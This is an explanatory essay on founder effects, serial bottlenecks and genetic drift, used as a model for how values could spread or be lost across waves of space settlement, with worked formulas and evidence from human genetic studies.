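# Founder effects and serial bottlenecks as a model of how values spread through waves of settlement

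## What is a founder effect, and how could it apply to values?

A founder effect is the loss of variety, and the random change in the mix that remains, when a small group leaves a larger population and starts a new one. The term comes from population genetics, the study of how the proportions of different genes in a population change over generations. A few emigrants cannot carry every form of every gene in the original population, and they rarely carry the forms in the same proportions, so their descendants inherit a smaller and different mix. When each new population sends out the founders of the next, the losses add up. This is called a serial founder effect, and it is a common explanation of why human genetic variety falls with distance from Africa.

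People who write about settling space have applied the founder effect to values. If a handful of people or machines start a society on another world, their values may become that society's values simply because they happened to be the founders.

In a town of 1,000 people, for example, 900 carry form A of some trait and 100 carry form B, and neither form has any advantage over the other. Ten people, picked at random, leave to start a colony. There is a 35 percent chance that none of them carries B, in which case the colony lacks B unless somebody brings it in later. There is a 39 percent chance that exactly one carries B, which gives the colony about the same proportions as the town. In the remaining 26 percent of cases, B makes up a fifth or more of the founders, at least double its share in the town.

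The gene variants that become more common through a founder effect can matter as much as those that are lost. One of the British colonists who settled Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, around 1814 apparently carried a rare gene for retinitis pigmentosa, a progressive form of blindness. In 1961, four of the 232 islanders whom researchers tested had the disease, or 1 in 58, compared with about 1 in 4,000 people worldwide.

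The biologist Ernst Mayr set out the founder principle in 1942. He illustrated it with the reef heron, a bird that is either grey or white, in an example Tyler reprints in *The Real Founder Effect*. Over most of the heron's range, white birds make up 10 to 30 percent of the population. At the edge of the range, all the birds on the Marquesas Islands and in New Zealand are grey, while half of those on the Tuamotu Islands are white. Mayr thought the make-up of the founders very likely explained the difference.

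Mayr was building on older theory. In *Evolution in Mendelian Populations*, Wright (1931) had already worked out how chance alone changes a population of limited size, and how much faster it does so in a small one. Wright also saw that a head count can mislead, because some parents leave many surviving offspring and others leave few. This can reduce the effective number "far below the actual number of parents", in Wright's words as quoted in *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026). Mayr later went further and argued that tiny founding groups play a critical part in the origin of new species. Experiments have given that claim equivocal support at best, but small founding groups lose variety whether or not it is true.

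### Drift, bottlenecks, selection and mutation

Drift is change in the shares of variants by chance alone. A variant is one of the alternative forms of a trait, such as the white or violet flowers of Mendel's pea plants, the textbook example that *Structural Drift* also uses. Variants of a gene are called alleles. In every generation some carriers happen to leave more offspring than others, so the shares rise and fall at random, and a variant whose share reaches zero stays there. The founder effect is a single, large episode of drift that happens when the settlers leave. Ordinary drift then continues in the colony and is strong as long as the colony stays small.

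A bottleneck is a period when a population consists of only a small number of individuals, whether or not anybody has moved. In 1775 a typhoon reduced the population of Pingelap, a Pacific atoll, to about 20 people, and today roughly a tenth of the islanders have achromatopsia, a complete inability to see colour. A founding puts the colony through a bottleneck but leaves the home population as it was.

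Selection, by contrast, spreads a variant because of what it does for its carriers. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay on which values spacefaring civilisations are likely to have, makes a selection argument that groups that care more about expanding into space will expand more. Given time, expansionist values could dominate the frontier even if the first settlers were a perfect cross-section of humanity.

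Mutation is the appearance of a new variant. The illustration that accompanies *Transition Processes in Technological Systems* (2025) shows a population of blue and red flowers gaining a yellow one. Founding and drift can only change how common existing variants are or remove them, so a lost variant can return only through mutation or newcomers.

In practice these causes are easy to confuse. Mayr attributed the many dwarf, giant and oddly coloured races on islands to rapid divergence in small populations. Tyler objects that island species also meet fewer competitors and can take up ways of life that rivals occupied on the mainland, which would produce odd races however varied the founders were. The objection comes from a short web page with no data, but the logic is sound. A colony may look unlike its parent population because its founders were unusual or because it changed after they landed.

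Founding a new colony does not always reduce variety, either. A founder effect requires a small number of founders, and some colonies have many. Lionfish that invaded the western Atlantic have reduced genetic diversity, but those that entered the Mediterranean from the Red Sea within roughly the past decade do not. *Invasion genomics of lionfish in the Mediterranean Sea* (2024) attributes this to a large number of colonisers.

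### Variety inside a colony and difference between colonies

Diversity within a colony can fall while the difference between colonies grows, so the two need separate names. Diversity, written H, is the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population carry different variants. In the town of 900 A and 100 B, it is about 18 percent. The difference between colonies is how far their proportions diverge. Geneticists usually express it as FST, the share of total diversity that lies between populations rather than within them.

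In the extreme case, the town founds a hundred colonies, each descended from a single person. Everybody within a colony is alike, so H is zero there. But about ninety of the colonies are all A and about ten are all B, so two people from different colonies still differ about 18 percent of the time. The town's variety has survived, but all of it is now between colonies. When each colony has more founders, only part of the variety shifts from within colonies to between them. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) summarizes the general result from genetic theory, which is that drift, on average, reduces the number of variants in a population and increases the differences among populations.

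So "settlement reduces the diversity of values" is ambiguous, because it could refer to diversity within each colony or across all of them. The hundred colonies together have as much variety as the town ever had, even though a child who grew up in one of them would meet none. The variety across colonies depends on each colony having drawn its founder from the town separately. If an all-A colony supplies the founders of the next ninety-nine, B is absent from every one of them.

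### What has to be true for values

Carrying the model over to values takes some assumptions that genes satisfy almost for free.

For the model to apply, values have to come in variants that an observer can tell apart. A person either has a given form of a gene or does not, but a commitment to equality comes in degrees and mixes with other commitments. The model suits questions with a short list of answers, such as whether the settlement may keep animals for food, whether land belongs to households or to everyone, and who gets a vote. A value variant can be one such answer or a whole value system. The choice of unit affects the result, because ten colonists who all believe in democracy have an H of zero on that question but may disagree about everything else.

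The colonists also have to be a sample of the people at home, but no real mission will choose them at random. Tyler uses the name "Founder Selection Effect" for the likelihood that the first individuals across a barrier are unrepresentative, with exceptional stamina and strength. The first people to move to Mars would presumably be unusually fond of technology and would have passed a selection test. Random sampling makes colonies differ from one another, while screening pushes them all in the same direction. Ten colonies whose founders passed the same test may therefore be both internally uniform and similar to each other, which random sampling alone would not lead us to expect. Planners could instead screen for variety, as an article in Scientific American recommends for genes, so that later generations have the best chance of carrying something useful in a new environment.

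Finally, the model assumes that the young, or the newly made, acquire their values from those present. A child gets genes only from two parents, but can pick up an opinion from a teacher, a book or a broadcast from Earth. Adults change their minds as well. The founders' mix of values matters a great deal where people learn mostly from their neighbours, but people in constant touch with home can adopt a value that no founder held, even if no new migrants arrive. This is the assumption most likely to fail for a human settlement within radio range of Earth.

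### The idea in writing on space settlement

Most writing on space settlement uses the idea informally. Cambias (2013), in *Sweringen and Spaceships*, claims that the first people to settle other worlds will have a disproportionate influence on the later history of any colony, so it matters a great deal who goes first. He adds that they must survive to have this influence, since the first English settlers in America vanished and had none. Rick Tumlinson, who founded a venture capital firm that invests in space companies, focuses instead on why people settle. He writes in *The values of family in space* that the societies of space "will be products of their founding purpose", and his examples range from company towns to crypto-democracies.

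*Mars Historical and Ethical Context* says there can be a "Founder Effect" in space because the first agreements about resources and government can last for a long time, and a settlement can get stuck with its initial technical, economic or political solutions. This mechanism is path dependence, in which early choices constrain later ones, rather than sampling. It would operate even if the settlers were perfectly representative of humanity. Evidence for one mechanism is not evidence for the other, although the two can reinforce each other, for example if an unrepresentative group writes the first constitution.

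King (2024) argues in *Value lock-in is happening now* that a tiny number of people will control who goes to Mars and what they do there. King expects them to set up new systems of government, which distance and slow communication will keep largely separate from Earth's. King thinks the decisive choices will be made within a decade or two and will be extremely hard to change afterwards.

Readers who replied to King were mostly unpersuaded. One compared a Mars base to Antarctica, which has permanent stations but nothing like a self-supporting economy, and where most people stay only briefly. Another accepted that founder effects would probably be strong in a successful Mars colony, but expected the colony to depend on Earth for decades and to be easy for others to supersede. On this view, whoever controls the space between the Earth and the Moon in 2050 has more potential influence over Mars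 in 2100 than whoever has landed the most people on Mars by 2040. This is a better objection than doubt about rockets because it accepts that a colony could be founded and questions whether the founders would be left alone long enough for the founding to matter.

One forum post argues that space settlements will farm fewer animals than present-day preferences suggest, because early settlers will be unusually keen on technology, and such people are more open to plant-based and cultured meat. It adds that animals are a wasteful way to make food where resources are scarce, and that early methods may persist out of inertia. Only the first reason depends on who the founders are. The main difficulty, which the post acknowledges, is that small human colonies on the Moon or Mars may come first, while AIs and digital people (minds that run as software) do most of the settling later, with little causal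 or cultural connection to those colonies. In that case, the first settlers' tastes would have little influence beyond their own colonies.

### Lock-in

Whether a founding matters beyond its own colony depends largely on value lock-in, a state in which one set of values holds a dominant position that is very hard to reverse. The philosopher William MacAskill's definition, as *what is lock in* reports it, covers an ideology that takes control of one area of the world, or all of it, and then persists for an extremely long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses a more exact definition of the global case, taken from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt one from outside it. Change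 need not be impossible under this definition, since the people in charge may be able to change course but never do so.

The same essay gives reasons why a first settlement could have such an effect. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first can keep it indefinitely. The initial distribution of systems then strongly shapes the final one, even if some later change hands by trade or gift. Human values have changed over history partly because children do not simply copy their parents, and that could end if the inhabitants are beings whose makers choose their preferences. Settlement could also be fast. Forethought estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each would carry tiny robots to build an industry on arrival and an artificial general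 intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

This argument depends on many assumptions. The essay concedes that every period in which defenders had the advantage has so far been temporary. Its imagined spacecraft also build radio telescopes to receive further instructions, so the colonies would not be cut off in the way Mayr's herons were. If the assumptions do hold, though, the accident of who was aboard would shape a star system's values for as long as anyone lived there, not only in the settlement's early years. A thousand colonies that all locked in the same values would meet the definition of global lock-in, while colonies that locked in different values would still form a varied civilisation, though one in which people were unlikely to change their minds.

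### When the founders are copies

Mayr's founders were separate animals, and human colonists are separate people who grew up in different families and picked up their values in different places, which is why the town example counts them as ten draws. AI systems, however, can multiply by copying. A ship might carry ten thousand copies of the same trained model, and the next ship ten thousand more. All the systems whose values descend from one trained model form a single value lineage, however many are running.

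It is unclear how many founders such a crew represents. A head count gives ten thousand, but the crew counts as one founder if the copies hold exactly the same values and keep holding them. Their values could diverge after landing if they learn from different surroundings. The number of founders also depends heavily on how many different models the senders start with, and on whether every ship loads its crew at home or each colony copies its own systems to seed the next. The count has to determine both how much the copies within a colony disagree about values and, separately, how much one such colony differs from another.

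## How much diversity does a chain of foundings remove, and where?

Suppose a home population divides equally among ten value systems. Diversity, H, is the chance that two people picked at random hold different value systems, so it starts at H₀ = 0.9. Twenty people leave and found a colony, which grows large. Twenty of its residents then found a second colony, and the process repeats until there are thirty colonies. In the thirtieth, H averages about 0.19.

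### One founding

To see where that number comes from, pick two residents of the first colony and trace each one's value system back to the founder who brought it. If there were k founders, and each had an equal influence on a colony that is now large, the two trails end at the same founder with probability 1/k. In that case the residents agree. With probability 1 − 1/k, the trails end at two different founders. Those two were random picks from the home population, so they disagree with probability H₀. The colony's expected diversity is therefore

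H₁ = H₀(1 − 1/k)

A colony with twenty founders keeps 95 percent of the home population's diversity, so H falls from 0.9 to 0.855. The size of the home population makes no difference as long as it is large. Twenty random emigrants carry the same 95 percent whether they come from a city of a million or a planet of ten billion.

Holsinger (2023) introduces drift with the simplest possible case, a population of two individuals that each carry one copy of a gene. The gene has two forms, with shares p and q. If the two individuals are founders, this case can also be used to check the formula. Both carry the first form with probability p², both carry the second with probability q², and they carry one of each with probability 2pq. Only a mixed pair leaves any diversity. In the colony it founds, half the members have each form, so two random members differ half the time. Average diversity across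 colonies is therefore half of 2pq. Diversity in the home population, H₀, is 2pq, so a colony keeps half of it on average, which matches the formula for k = 2. The formula gives only the average over many colonies, and each colony in this example has an H of either 0 or 0.5.

Most genes come in pairs, one copy from each parent, so k founders bring 2k copies and the formula becomes H₁ = H₀(1 − 1/(2k)). All else being equal, a crew's values lose diversity about twice as fast as its genes. With twenty founders, the loss is 2.5 percent for genes and 5 percent for a question to which each person has a single answer.

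### Thirty foundings in a row

The founders of the second colony are a random sample of the first, so the same step applies again with H₁ in place of H₀. After n foundings,

Hₙ = H₀(1 − 1/k)ⁿ

In the example, H is 0.70 in the fifth colony, 0.54 in the tenth, 0.32 in the twentieth and 0.19 in the thirtieth. A gene that started at the same diversity would still have 0.42 in the thirtieth colony. Each founding removes 5 percent of the remaining diversity, so the first lowers H by 0.045 and the thirtieth by only 0.010. Half the diversity is gone after about 14 foundings, whereas with 200 founders per ship it would take nearly 140.

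The founding parties can differ in size, because each multiplies H by its own factor of 1 − 1/k. A single very small party can therefore remove much of the diversity. If 29 of the ships carry twenty people and one carries two, the thirtieth colony has an H of 0.10 instead of 0.19, whether the small ship was the third or the twenty-third. The small ship's position does matter to the other colonies, because an early small party lowers the diversity of every colony after it.

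The figure of 0.19 is an average, and few real chains would end at that value. In a little under half of them, everyone in the thirtieth colony would hold the same value system. Most of the others would have two value systems left, occasionally three. *The effect of multiple paternity on genetic diversity during and after colonisation* (Rafajlović, Eriksson and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar split in simulations of a marine snail living on a row of islands off a mainland, with occasional migrants between neighbours. On the farthest islands, short bursts of high diversity interrupted long periods in which the snails were almost or entirely alike genetically.

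### Why rare variants go first

A single founding misses a variant with share p when none of the k founders carries it, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With twenty founders, that probability is about 82 percent for a value system held by 1 percent of people, 36 percent for one held by 5 percent, and 12 percent for one held by 10 percent.

Such losses barely reduce H. Suppose 5 percent of the home population holds an eleventh value system and the original ten divide the rest equally. H₀ is then 0.907. If the colony loses the eleventh system and the other ten take up its share equally, H is 0.900. The colony has lost one of eleven value systems, but H has fallen by less than 1 percent. The drop is small because only about one random pair in ten includes holders of the rare system, and most of those pairs still disagree when people with more common views replace them.

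Even the ten common systems disappear faster than H falls. Each has a 12 percent chance of missing the first ship, so the first founding removes 1.2 of the ten on average, while H drops by only 5 percent. By the thirtieth colony, fewer than two remain on average. A study of whether minority views survive therefore needs to count variants as well as measure H. To have a 95 percent chance of carrying a view that 5 percent of people hold, a ship needs at least 59 randomly chosen founders. For a view that 1 percent hold, it needs at least 299.

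A rare variant that survives a founding tends to become more common. Peter and Slatkin (2013) explain why in *Detecting range expansions from genetic data*. Chance alone does not change a variant's expected share, so our 5 percent view still averages 5 percent across many possible colonies. But 36 percent of those colonies have none of it, so its share in the other 64 percent must average 7.8 percent. Each further founding repeats this effect, so surviving variants are on average more common the farther a colony is from the origin.

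Peter and Slatkin devised a test of which way settlers travelled. Their directionality index compares how common shared gene variants are in two populations, averaged over all those variants. In simulations, the index grew with distance from the origin when a population was expanding, but stayed near zero when neighbours had only exchanged migrants for a very long time. FST, the between-population share of diversity, rose with distance in both cases, so it could not separate the two histories. It also carries no information about direction, because FST between A and B is the same as FST between B and A.

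A custom can therefore be rare at home and common at the frontier without anybody having preferred it, but this would be very hard to prove for any particular custom. Peter and Slatkin needed more than a thousand shared genetic variants to detect an expansion reliably from two sampled individuals, because each variant's frequency rises or falls largely at random. No survey of values has close to that many independent questions.

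### Chains and stars

In a star, the founders of every colony come from home rather than from the previous colony. Each colony goes through one founding, so H is 0.855 in all thirty. Two residents of different colonies trace back to independent picks from the home population, so they differ with probability H₀, or 0.9.

In a chain, a resident of colony i and a resident of a later colony j differ with probability Hᵢ, the diversity of the earlier colony. For example, a resident of colony 20 inherited their values, ship by ship, from a random member of colony 10. That resident therefore differs from a resident of colony 10 with probability 0.54, the same as for two residents of colony 10. The ten foundings in between affect how much the people of colony 20 differ from one another, but not how much they differ from the people of colony 10.

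So how much two colonies differ depends more on their position in the chain than on the distance between them. Residents of colonies 1 and 2 differ 86 percent of the time, and so do residents of colonies 1 and 30. Residents of colonies 29 and 30 differ only 20 percent of the time. Societies at the far end of the chain are internally uniform and also much like each other.

| Thirty colonies of equal size, twenty founders each | Chain | Star |
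|---|---|---|
| Diversity inside colony 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Diversity inside colony 30 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Residents of colonies 1 and 30 differ | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Residents of colonies 29 and 30 differ | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Two people from anywhere in the thirty differ | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| FST across all thirty colonies | 20% | 5% |

In the last two rows, the chain has the higher FST but less variety both within and between its colonies. FST is the share of total diversity that lies between colonies, so it can rise when the total falls. In the chain it is higher because diversity inside colonies has fallen faster than the diversity of the whole. Comparing settlement plans therefore requires looking at the total as well as how it divides.

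Real settlement would probably mix the two patterns, and the rule for a chain extends to any branching pattern. The chance that residents of two different colonies differ equals the H of the last population that their founders' routes had in common. If the home population starts five separate chains of six colonies each, the last colony in each chain has an H of 0.66, and residents of different chains differ 90 percent of the time. The number of colonies and the size of the crews are the same as in a single chain of thirty, so the difference in diversity comes entirely from shortening the chains.

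### What the formulas assume

All of this assumes that the founders are a random sample, the colony grows large quickly, no new variants appear, and nobody from elsewhere joins or influences the colony later. If one of these assumptions fails, the direction of the error is usually easy to work out.

The most obvious problem is that founders who know each other may share values. If a ship carries ten couples and each couple agrees about everything, the twenty people count as only ten founders when measuring diversity of values, and the thirtieth colony has an H of about 0.04 instead of 0.19. Deliberate recruitment can preserve diversity. A planner who picked two people from each of the ten value systems would lose none in the first founding, because the crew would have the same mix as the population at home.

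The assumption of no contact applies after a new population is founded. *Genetic signatures of a range expansion in natura* describes how, in natural populations, founders create differences between populations and later migrants reduce them. Where the edge stays connected to the core, an expansion may lose very little diversity. *Combined Evidence Reveals the Origin of a Rapid Range Expansion* documents a rapid expansion that kept its genetic diversity and had only a weak founder effect, and it points to migratory species as animals that can keep exchanging genes between edge and core.

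### Drift through space and the effective number of founders

The formula for a chain of foundings is the same as the standard formula for drift in one population that never moves. In the drift model, the population has a fixed number of members, and each generation is a random sample of the one before. Diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation, where N is the number of members if each carries one copy. In a chain of foundings, each colony takes the place of a generation. Slatkin and Excoffier (2012), in *Serial Founder Effects During Range Expansion*, showed that this correspondence is exact enough to use. A gene variant's share changes along a line of colonies much as it changes over generations in a single population. In our example, the loss of diversity from home to colony 30 is like the loss in one isolated group of twenty people over thirty generations.

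Much of the existing theory on drift therefore carries over. For instance, if a variant has no advantage, its chance of eventually taking over completely equals its starting share. In a long enough chain, one of the ten value systems will take over the frontier, and each has a one in ten chance of doing so. But the history of a civilisation differs from ordinary drift in an important way, because the earlier colonies still exist, whereas the earlier generations of a drifting population die and whatever they alone carried is lost. The value systems missing from colony 30 may still be common in colony 3, which is why two people picked at random from the whole chain still differ 56 percent of the time.

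The correspondence holds when the population size is kₑ, which Slatkin and Excoffier call the effective number of founders. This is the number of independently drawn founders that would produce the actual loss of diversity, and it can differ greatly from the number of people who settle. Slatkin and Excoffier derive it for colonies that grow gradually and exchange migrants, so it covers some cases that the simple formula leaves out.

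Unequal influence is one reason for the gap. If half of a new colony adopts the captain's values and the other half divides equally among the other nineteen founders, two residents' values trace back to the same founder 26 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The rate would be the same with 3.8 equally influential founders, so kₑ is 3.8 and the colony's diversity is 0.66 instead of 0.86. Human groups have captains, preachers and popular teachers, so this weakness in the simple formula is probably more serious for values than for genes, where even a very prolific founder can have only so many children.

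The effective number of founders can also exceed the number who arrive, because a mated female can carry genes from several males who stayed behind. In the snail model of Rafajlović and colleagues, a single female typically founds each island, carrying eggs that several males may have fertilised. If she mated with only one male, her brood contains four copies of each gene, two from her and two from him, and the founding removes a quarter of the diversity, as the 2k rule gives for a pair. If she had ten males available, the loss under the model's assumptions is about 15 percent, equivalent to 6.7 copies. These differences compound over ten islands. Multiple mates raised diversity during colonisation by 10 to 300 percent, with the largest gain on the farthest island.

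### A chain of a hundred populations

DeGiorgio, Degnan and Rosenberg (2011) give the most detailed treatment of a chain in *Coalescence-Time Distributions in a Serial Founder Model of Human Evolutionary History*. They traced pairs of gene copies back to a common ancestor, much as we traced pairs of residents back to a founder, but they also tracked when the lines of descent meet. These lines meet sooner in small populations, so the common ancestors of people in late colonies tend to cluster in the bottlenecks.

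DeGiorgio and colleagues' main model has 100 populations in a row. Each begins with 250 people and stays at that size for two generations, then jumps to 10,000. After 19 more generations, some of its members found the next population. Nobody migrates between populations after a founding, and the whole process takes 2,079 generations. They chose these numbers as reasonable for the spread of modern humans, with 250 as a typical size for a small, isolated group of hunter-gatherers.

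Diversity in this model declines almost in a straight line with distance from the source because each founding is mild. Two generations at 250 people, or 500 copies of each gene, remove about 0.4 percent of the diversity by the 2k rule, so the amount left to lose hardly changes from one step to the next. The first founding removes 0.4 percent of the original diversity and the last removes a little under 0.3 percent, a curve so slight that only very precise data would show it. The same mathematics produces the more obvious curve in the ten-value example, where each founding removes a larger share and the losses shrink from 0.045 to 0.010.

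Populations far from the source are also more similar to each other, with lower FST, than populations close to it. This follows from the rule for Hᵢ, since two late populations share a long series of bottlenecks before they separate, while two early ones share few or none. Populations 99 and 100 separated only 21 generations ago and have had little time to drift apart, while populations 1 and 2 separated at the beginning. FST also rises with the distance between two populations.

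DeGiorgio and colleagues also tried a version in which six of the new populations stayed at 250 people for 16 generations instead of two, as might happen when settlers cross an ocean or a mountain range. Diversity then fell gradually, with small drops at the six crossings, and populations on the same side of a crossing were more alike. A settlement that spread easily among the moons of one planet but rarely reached another star might leave a similar pattern.

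They then compared the chain with a star-like model, in which all the populations split from the source at the same moment. Populations representing distant places are smaller, so that each undergoes as much drift as its counterpart in the chain. Diversity within populations declined almost exactly as it did in the chain. But unlike in the chain, every pair of populations was equally dissimilar, wherever the two were, and FST was highest rather than lowest for pairs far from the source.

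Researchers cannot tell a chain from a star by measuring diversity within each colony, however carefully. They have to compare colonies with one another, as geneticists do when they test the chain against human data. Likewise, a survey of values could not tell the two apart if it reported only how much the residents of each settlement agreed among themselves.

### Slow growth after landing

The simple formula assumes that a colony becomes large at once. If it stays small for a while, drift keeps removing diversity, and each generation of size N multiplies H by another factor of 1 − 1/N. The total loss therefore depends on how long the bottleneck lasts relative to the colony's size. Ten generations at a hundred people remove about as much diversity as one generation at ten.

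Growth rates therefore matter as much as crew sizes. A colony that starts with twenty people and doubles every generation loses nearly 10 percent of its diversity by the time it is large, about twice the loss at landing, and its effective number of founders is about 10. If it grows by only 10 percent per generation, it loses 43 percent, and its effective number of founders is little more than two. For values, a generation is one round of newcomers learning from those already present, and it could be much shorter than the time between parents and children. If rounds are shorter, more rounds of drift occur before the colony is large.

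A colony that never becomes very large also loses diversity while it waits to send out a ship of its own. A formula in the snail model separates this loss from the loss at foundings. Each island in the model has 100 females and 100 males. If each female mates once, and one female on average leaves for the next island every 20 generations, the founding removes 25 percent of the diversity and the wait removes about 7 percent. If a female left only once every 200 generations, the wait would remove 43 percent, more than the founding.

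Slow expansion also makes the history harder to reconstruct. Peter and Slatkin found that their index detected rapid and recent expansions more easily than slow or old ones, because drift between foundings blurs the pattern they leave. If settlement takes long enough, a visitor who finds uniform colonies may be unable to tell how much of the uniformity goes back to the founders.

### New variants

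People also invent values. Suppose that a settled colony has N members and that everyone in a new generation copies a random member of the last, except for a fraction m who come up with a value system that nobody has held before. Trace two members back through the generations. In each generation the trails meet with probability 1/N, and one of them reaches an innovator with probability of about 2m. The two members agree if the trails meet before either reaches an innovator, and the chance of that is 1/N divided by (1/N + 2m), or 1/(1 + 2Nm). Diversity therefore settles at

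H = 2Nm/(1 + 2Nm)

At that level, innovation adds as much diversity as drift removes. DeGiorgio and colleagues' formula reduces to the same balance when population size has been constant for a very long time. For genes carried in pairs, 4Nm replaces 2Nm.

With one innovator per thousand members in each generation, a colony that stayed at 20 people would have an H of only 0.04. A colony of 500 would have an H of 0.5, and a colony would need 4,500 people to sustain the home population's starting value of 0.9. Large colonies maintain more diversity because they lose variants more slowly and have more people to think of new ones.

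Diversity can take a very long time to reach this balance. If the thirtieth colony in our chain begins with an H of 0.19 and grows at once to 4,500 people, it needs about 300 generations to close half the gap. But the effects of the founding fade given enough time. When DeGiorgio and colleagues moved the first founding back from 2,079 generations ago to 40,000 and changed nothing else, the decline in diversity along the chain almost vanished.

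In this model every innovation is new, so a colony can regain all of its diversity (H) without regaining any of the value systems that its founders did not bring with them. Lost values may be easier to recover in reality than in the model, because when a question has only a few possible answers, somebody is likely to think of a lost one again.

Innovation also keeps diversity from falling towards zero along the chain. Suppose that colonies grow large at once and wait ten generations before sending out the next twenty founders, with one innovator per thousand as before. The thirtieth colony then has an H of about 0.35 instead of 0.19, and diversity levels off at just under 0.3 however long the chain becomes. If colonies wait a hundred generations, it levels off at nearly 0.8. Waiting reduces diversity while a colony is small but restores it once the colony is large, so the most diversity is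 lost when colonies grow slowly but send out their next founders as soon as they can.

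## Do human genes record a chain of foundings?

The farther a people lives from East Africa, measured along a plausible land route, the less genetic diversity it tends to have. The decline is roughly linear. Many geneticists have attributed it to a serial founder effect that began in Africa and ended at the far end of South America. Critics accept the pattern but argue that later mixing between peoples could have produced it with few or no bottlenecks.

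### A straight line out of Africa

Ramachandran, Deshpande and colleagues (2005), in *Support from the relationship of genetic and geographic distance in human populations*, measured the decline in 1,027 people from 53 populations. They used 783 microsatellites, places in the genome where a short DNA sequence repeats and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Each number of repeats counts as a separate variant when calculating H.

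The shortest path from Ethiopia to Brazil crosses the Atlantic, but people reached South America by way of Asia and the Bering Strait. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore measured distances between continents through fixed points on land, such as Cairo, Phnom Penh and Anadyr in the far east of Russia. Distance measured this way accounted for 78 percent of the variation in FST between pairs of populations, compared with 59 percent for shortest paths.

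They first measured distance from Addis Ababa in Ethiopia. The fitted line starts at an H of 0.768 and falls by 0.0065 for every thousand kilometres. Distance accounts for 76 percent of the variation in diversity among the populations (R² = 0.76). Along the whole line, H falls by about 0.12, or 16 percent of its starting value. Seven successive crews of twenty people would lose about as much diversity, according to the formula for genes.

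Ethiopia was only an assumed origin, so Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the calculation with 4,210 starting points spread evenly over the world's land. The 936 points in Africa gave R² values from 0.757 to 0.870, and the highest value elsewhere was 0.744. South American origins fitted moderately well, but with the slope reversed. Diversity rises with distance from South America, as it should if people arrived there late. The best fit came from a point in Cameroon rather than Ethiopia, but the study had too few African samples, especially from the east and north, to show where in Africa the expansion began.

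The paper also shows that FST rises with distance almost as regularly as H falls. This is not separate evidence, because FST depends on the diversity within the two populations it compares. Ramachandran and colleagues could calculate each population's H to within 3 percent from the FST line alone.

### A hundred foundings, or ten, or a thousand

Ramachandran and colleagues then simulated a chain of 100 foundings by 250 people each, with no migration between colonies afterwards. Diversity fell by 0.12, as in the real data, but they had chosen the number and size of the foundings to reproduce that fall. The match shows that a chain of foundings by groups of a believable size could have produced the decline. It would be stronger evidence for such a chain if the two numbers had come from an independent source.

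The slope determines only the ratio of the number of foundings to the number of founders in each. Ten foundings by 25 people, 100 by 250 and 1,000 by 2,500 all remove almost exactly the same amount of diversity. But a party of 25 can easily lose a fairly common variant, while a party of 2,500 carries nearly all variants except the rarest. The figure of 250 is the same hunter-gatherer estimate that DeGiorgio and colleagues used, and it could not have come from the genetic data.

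The paper also concludes that drift caused at least 76 to 78 percent of the variation in diversity among human populations, which leaves at most 22 to 24 percent for selection. This conclusion is too strong, because R² measures how closely the populations follow the line, whatever produced it. If mixing between peoples helped produce the line, it accounts for some of the variation that the paper attributes to drift.

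### Larger samples and single continents

The decline itself has held up in larger samples. In *Population Structure in a Comprehensive Genomic Data Set on Human Microsatellite Variation*, Pemberton, DeGiorgio and Rosenberg (2013) merged eight data sets into one of 5,795 people from 267 populations. In the 239 populations they used to test the decline, distance from Addis Ababa accounted for 84 percent of the variation. The merged data include nearly everyone from the 2005 study, so this is not a fully independent check. Pemberton and colleagues also left out populations known to have recent mixed ancestry, such as Latin American mestizos. That is sensible in a study of ancient expansion, but it makes the decline look more regular than it would in a sample of everyone alive, and it does not remove the effects of older mixing.

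If a chain of foundings produced the worldwide decline, a similar decline should appear within a continent that people entered at one end. Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic Variation and Population Structure in Native Americans*, looked for this pattern in 29 Native American populations. Native Americans had lower diversity than people from any other continent, and within the Americas, diversity was highest in the north and lowest in South America. Genetic similarity to Siberians also decreased from north to south.

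Within the Americas, the trend runs in the predicted direction, but the fit is much looser. Even measured from central Canada, the starting point that fits best, distance accounts for only about 19 percent of the variation, compared with 74 percent worldwide in the same study. The figure rises to 34 percent if a kilometre along the coast counts as a tenth of a kilometre inland, which suggests that people spread more easily along coasts. Wang and colleagues tried several ratios and this one fitted best, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But every ratio that made coasts harder to travel than the interior fitted worse than those that did not.

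Native American populations also differ from each other more than the simplest version of the chain predicts. In the model of DeGiorgio and colleagues, populations far from the source are unusually similar to each other. Yet FST among Native American populations is 0.081, higher than within any other region, and it is highest in eastern South America, near the end of the route. This is partly because diversity within these populations is low, as Wang and colleagues point out. The colonies in DeGiorgio's model also grow to 10,000 people, whereas peoples such as the Ache and the Surui, who have the lowest diversity of any in the study, live in isolation. They may therefore have lost some of their diversity long after their ancestors arrived.

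### The spread of Bantu speakers

The more recent Bantu expansion allows a sharper test. People who spoke Bantu languages began to spread from western Africa between 6,000 and 4,000 years ago, and about 350 million people now speak more than 500 of these languages across the southern half of the continent. Earlier genetic studies had not found the expected loss of diversity along the route. Fortes-Lima, Burgarella and colleagues looked for it again in *The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa* (2023), using new data from 1,526 Bantu speakers in 147 populations.

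Fortes-Lima and colleagues wanted to distinguish serial founding from isolation by distance. In isolation by distance, people mostly find partners nearby, so populations become less alike the farther apart they live, even without an expansion. Both processes make genetic similarity fall with distance, and the Bantu data showed that pattern clearly. But only serial founding should also make diversity fall steadily with distance from the place where the expansion began. The researchers measured diversity in three ways, and all three supported a decline from western Africa towards the east and south.

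Bantu speakers also had children with the people they met, including rainforest hunter-gatherers in the west and Khoe-San peoples in the south. This could have hidden a founder effect or imitated one. When the team excluded the stretches of each person's DNA that came from outside west-central Africa, the decline became stronger. Mixing with local groups was also more recent farther from Cameroon, as expected if the migrants arrived there later, although distance accounted for only 20 percent of the variation in dates.

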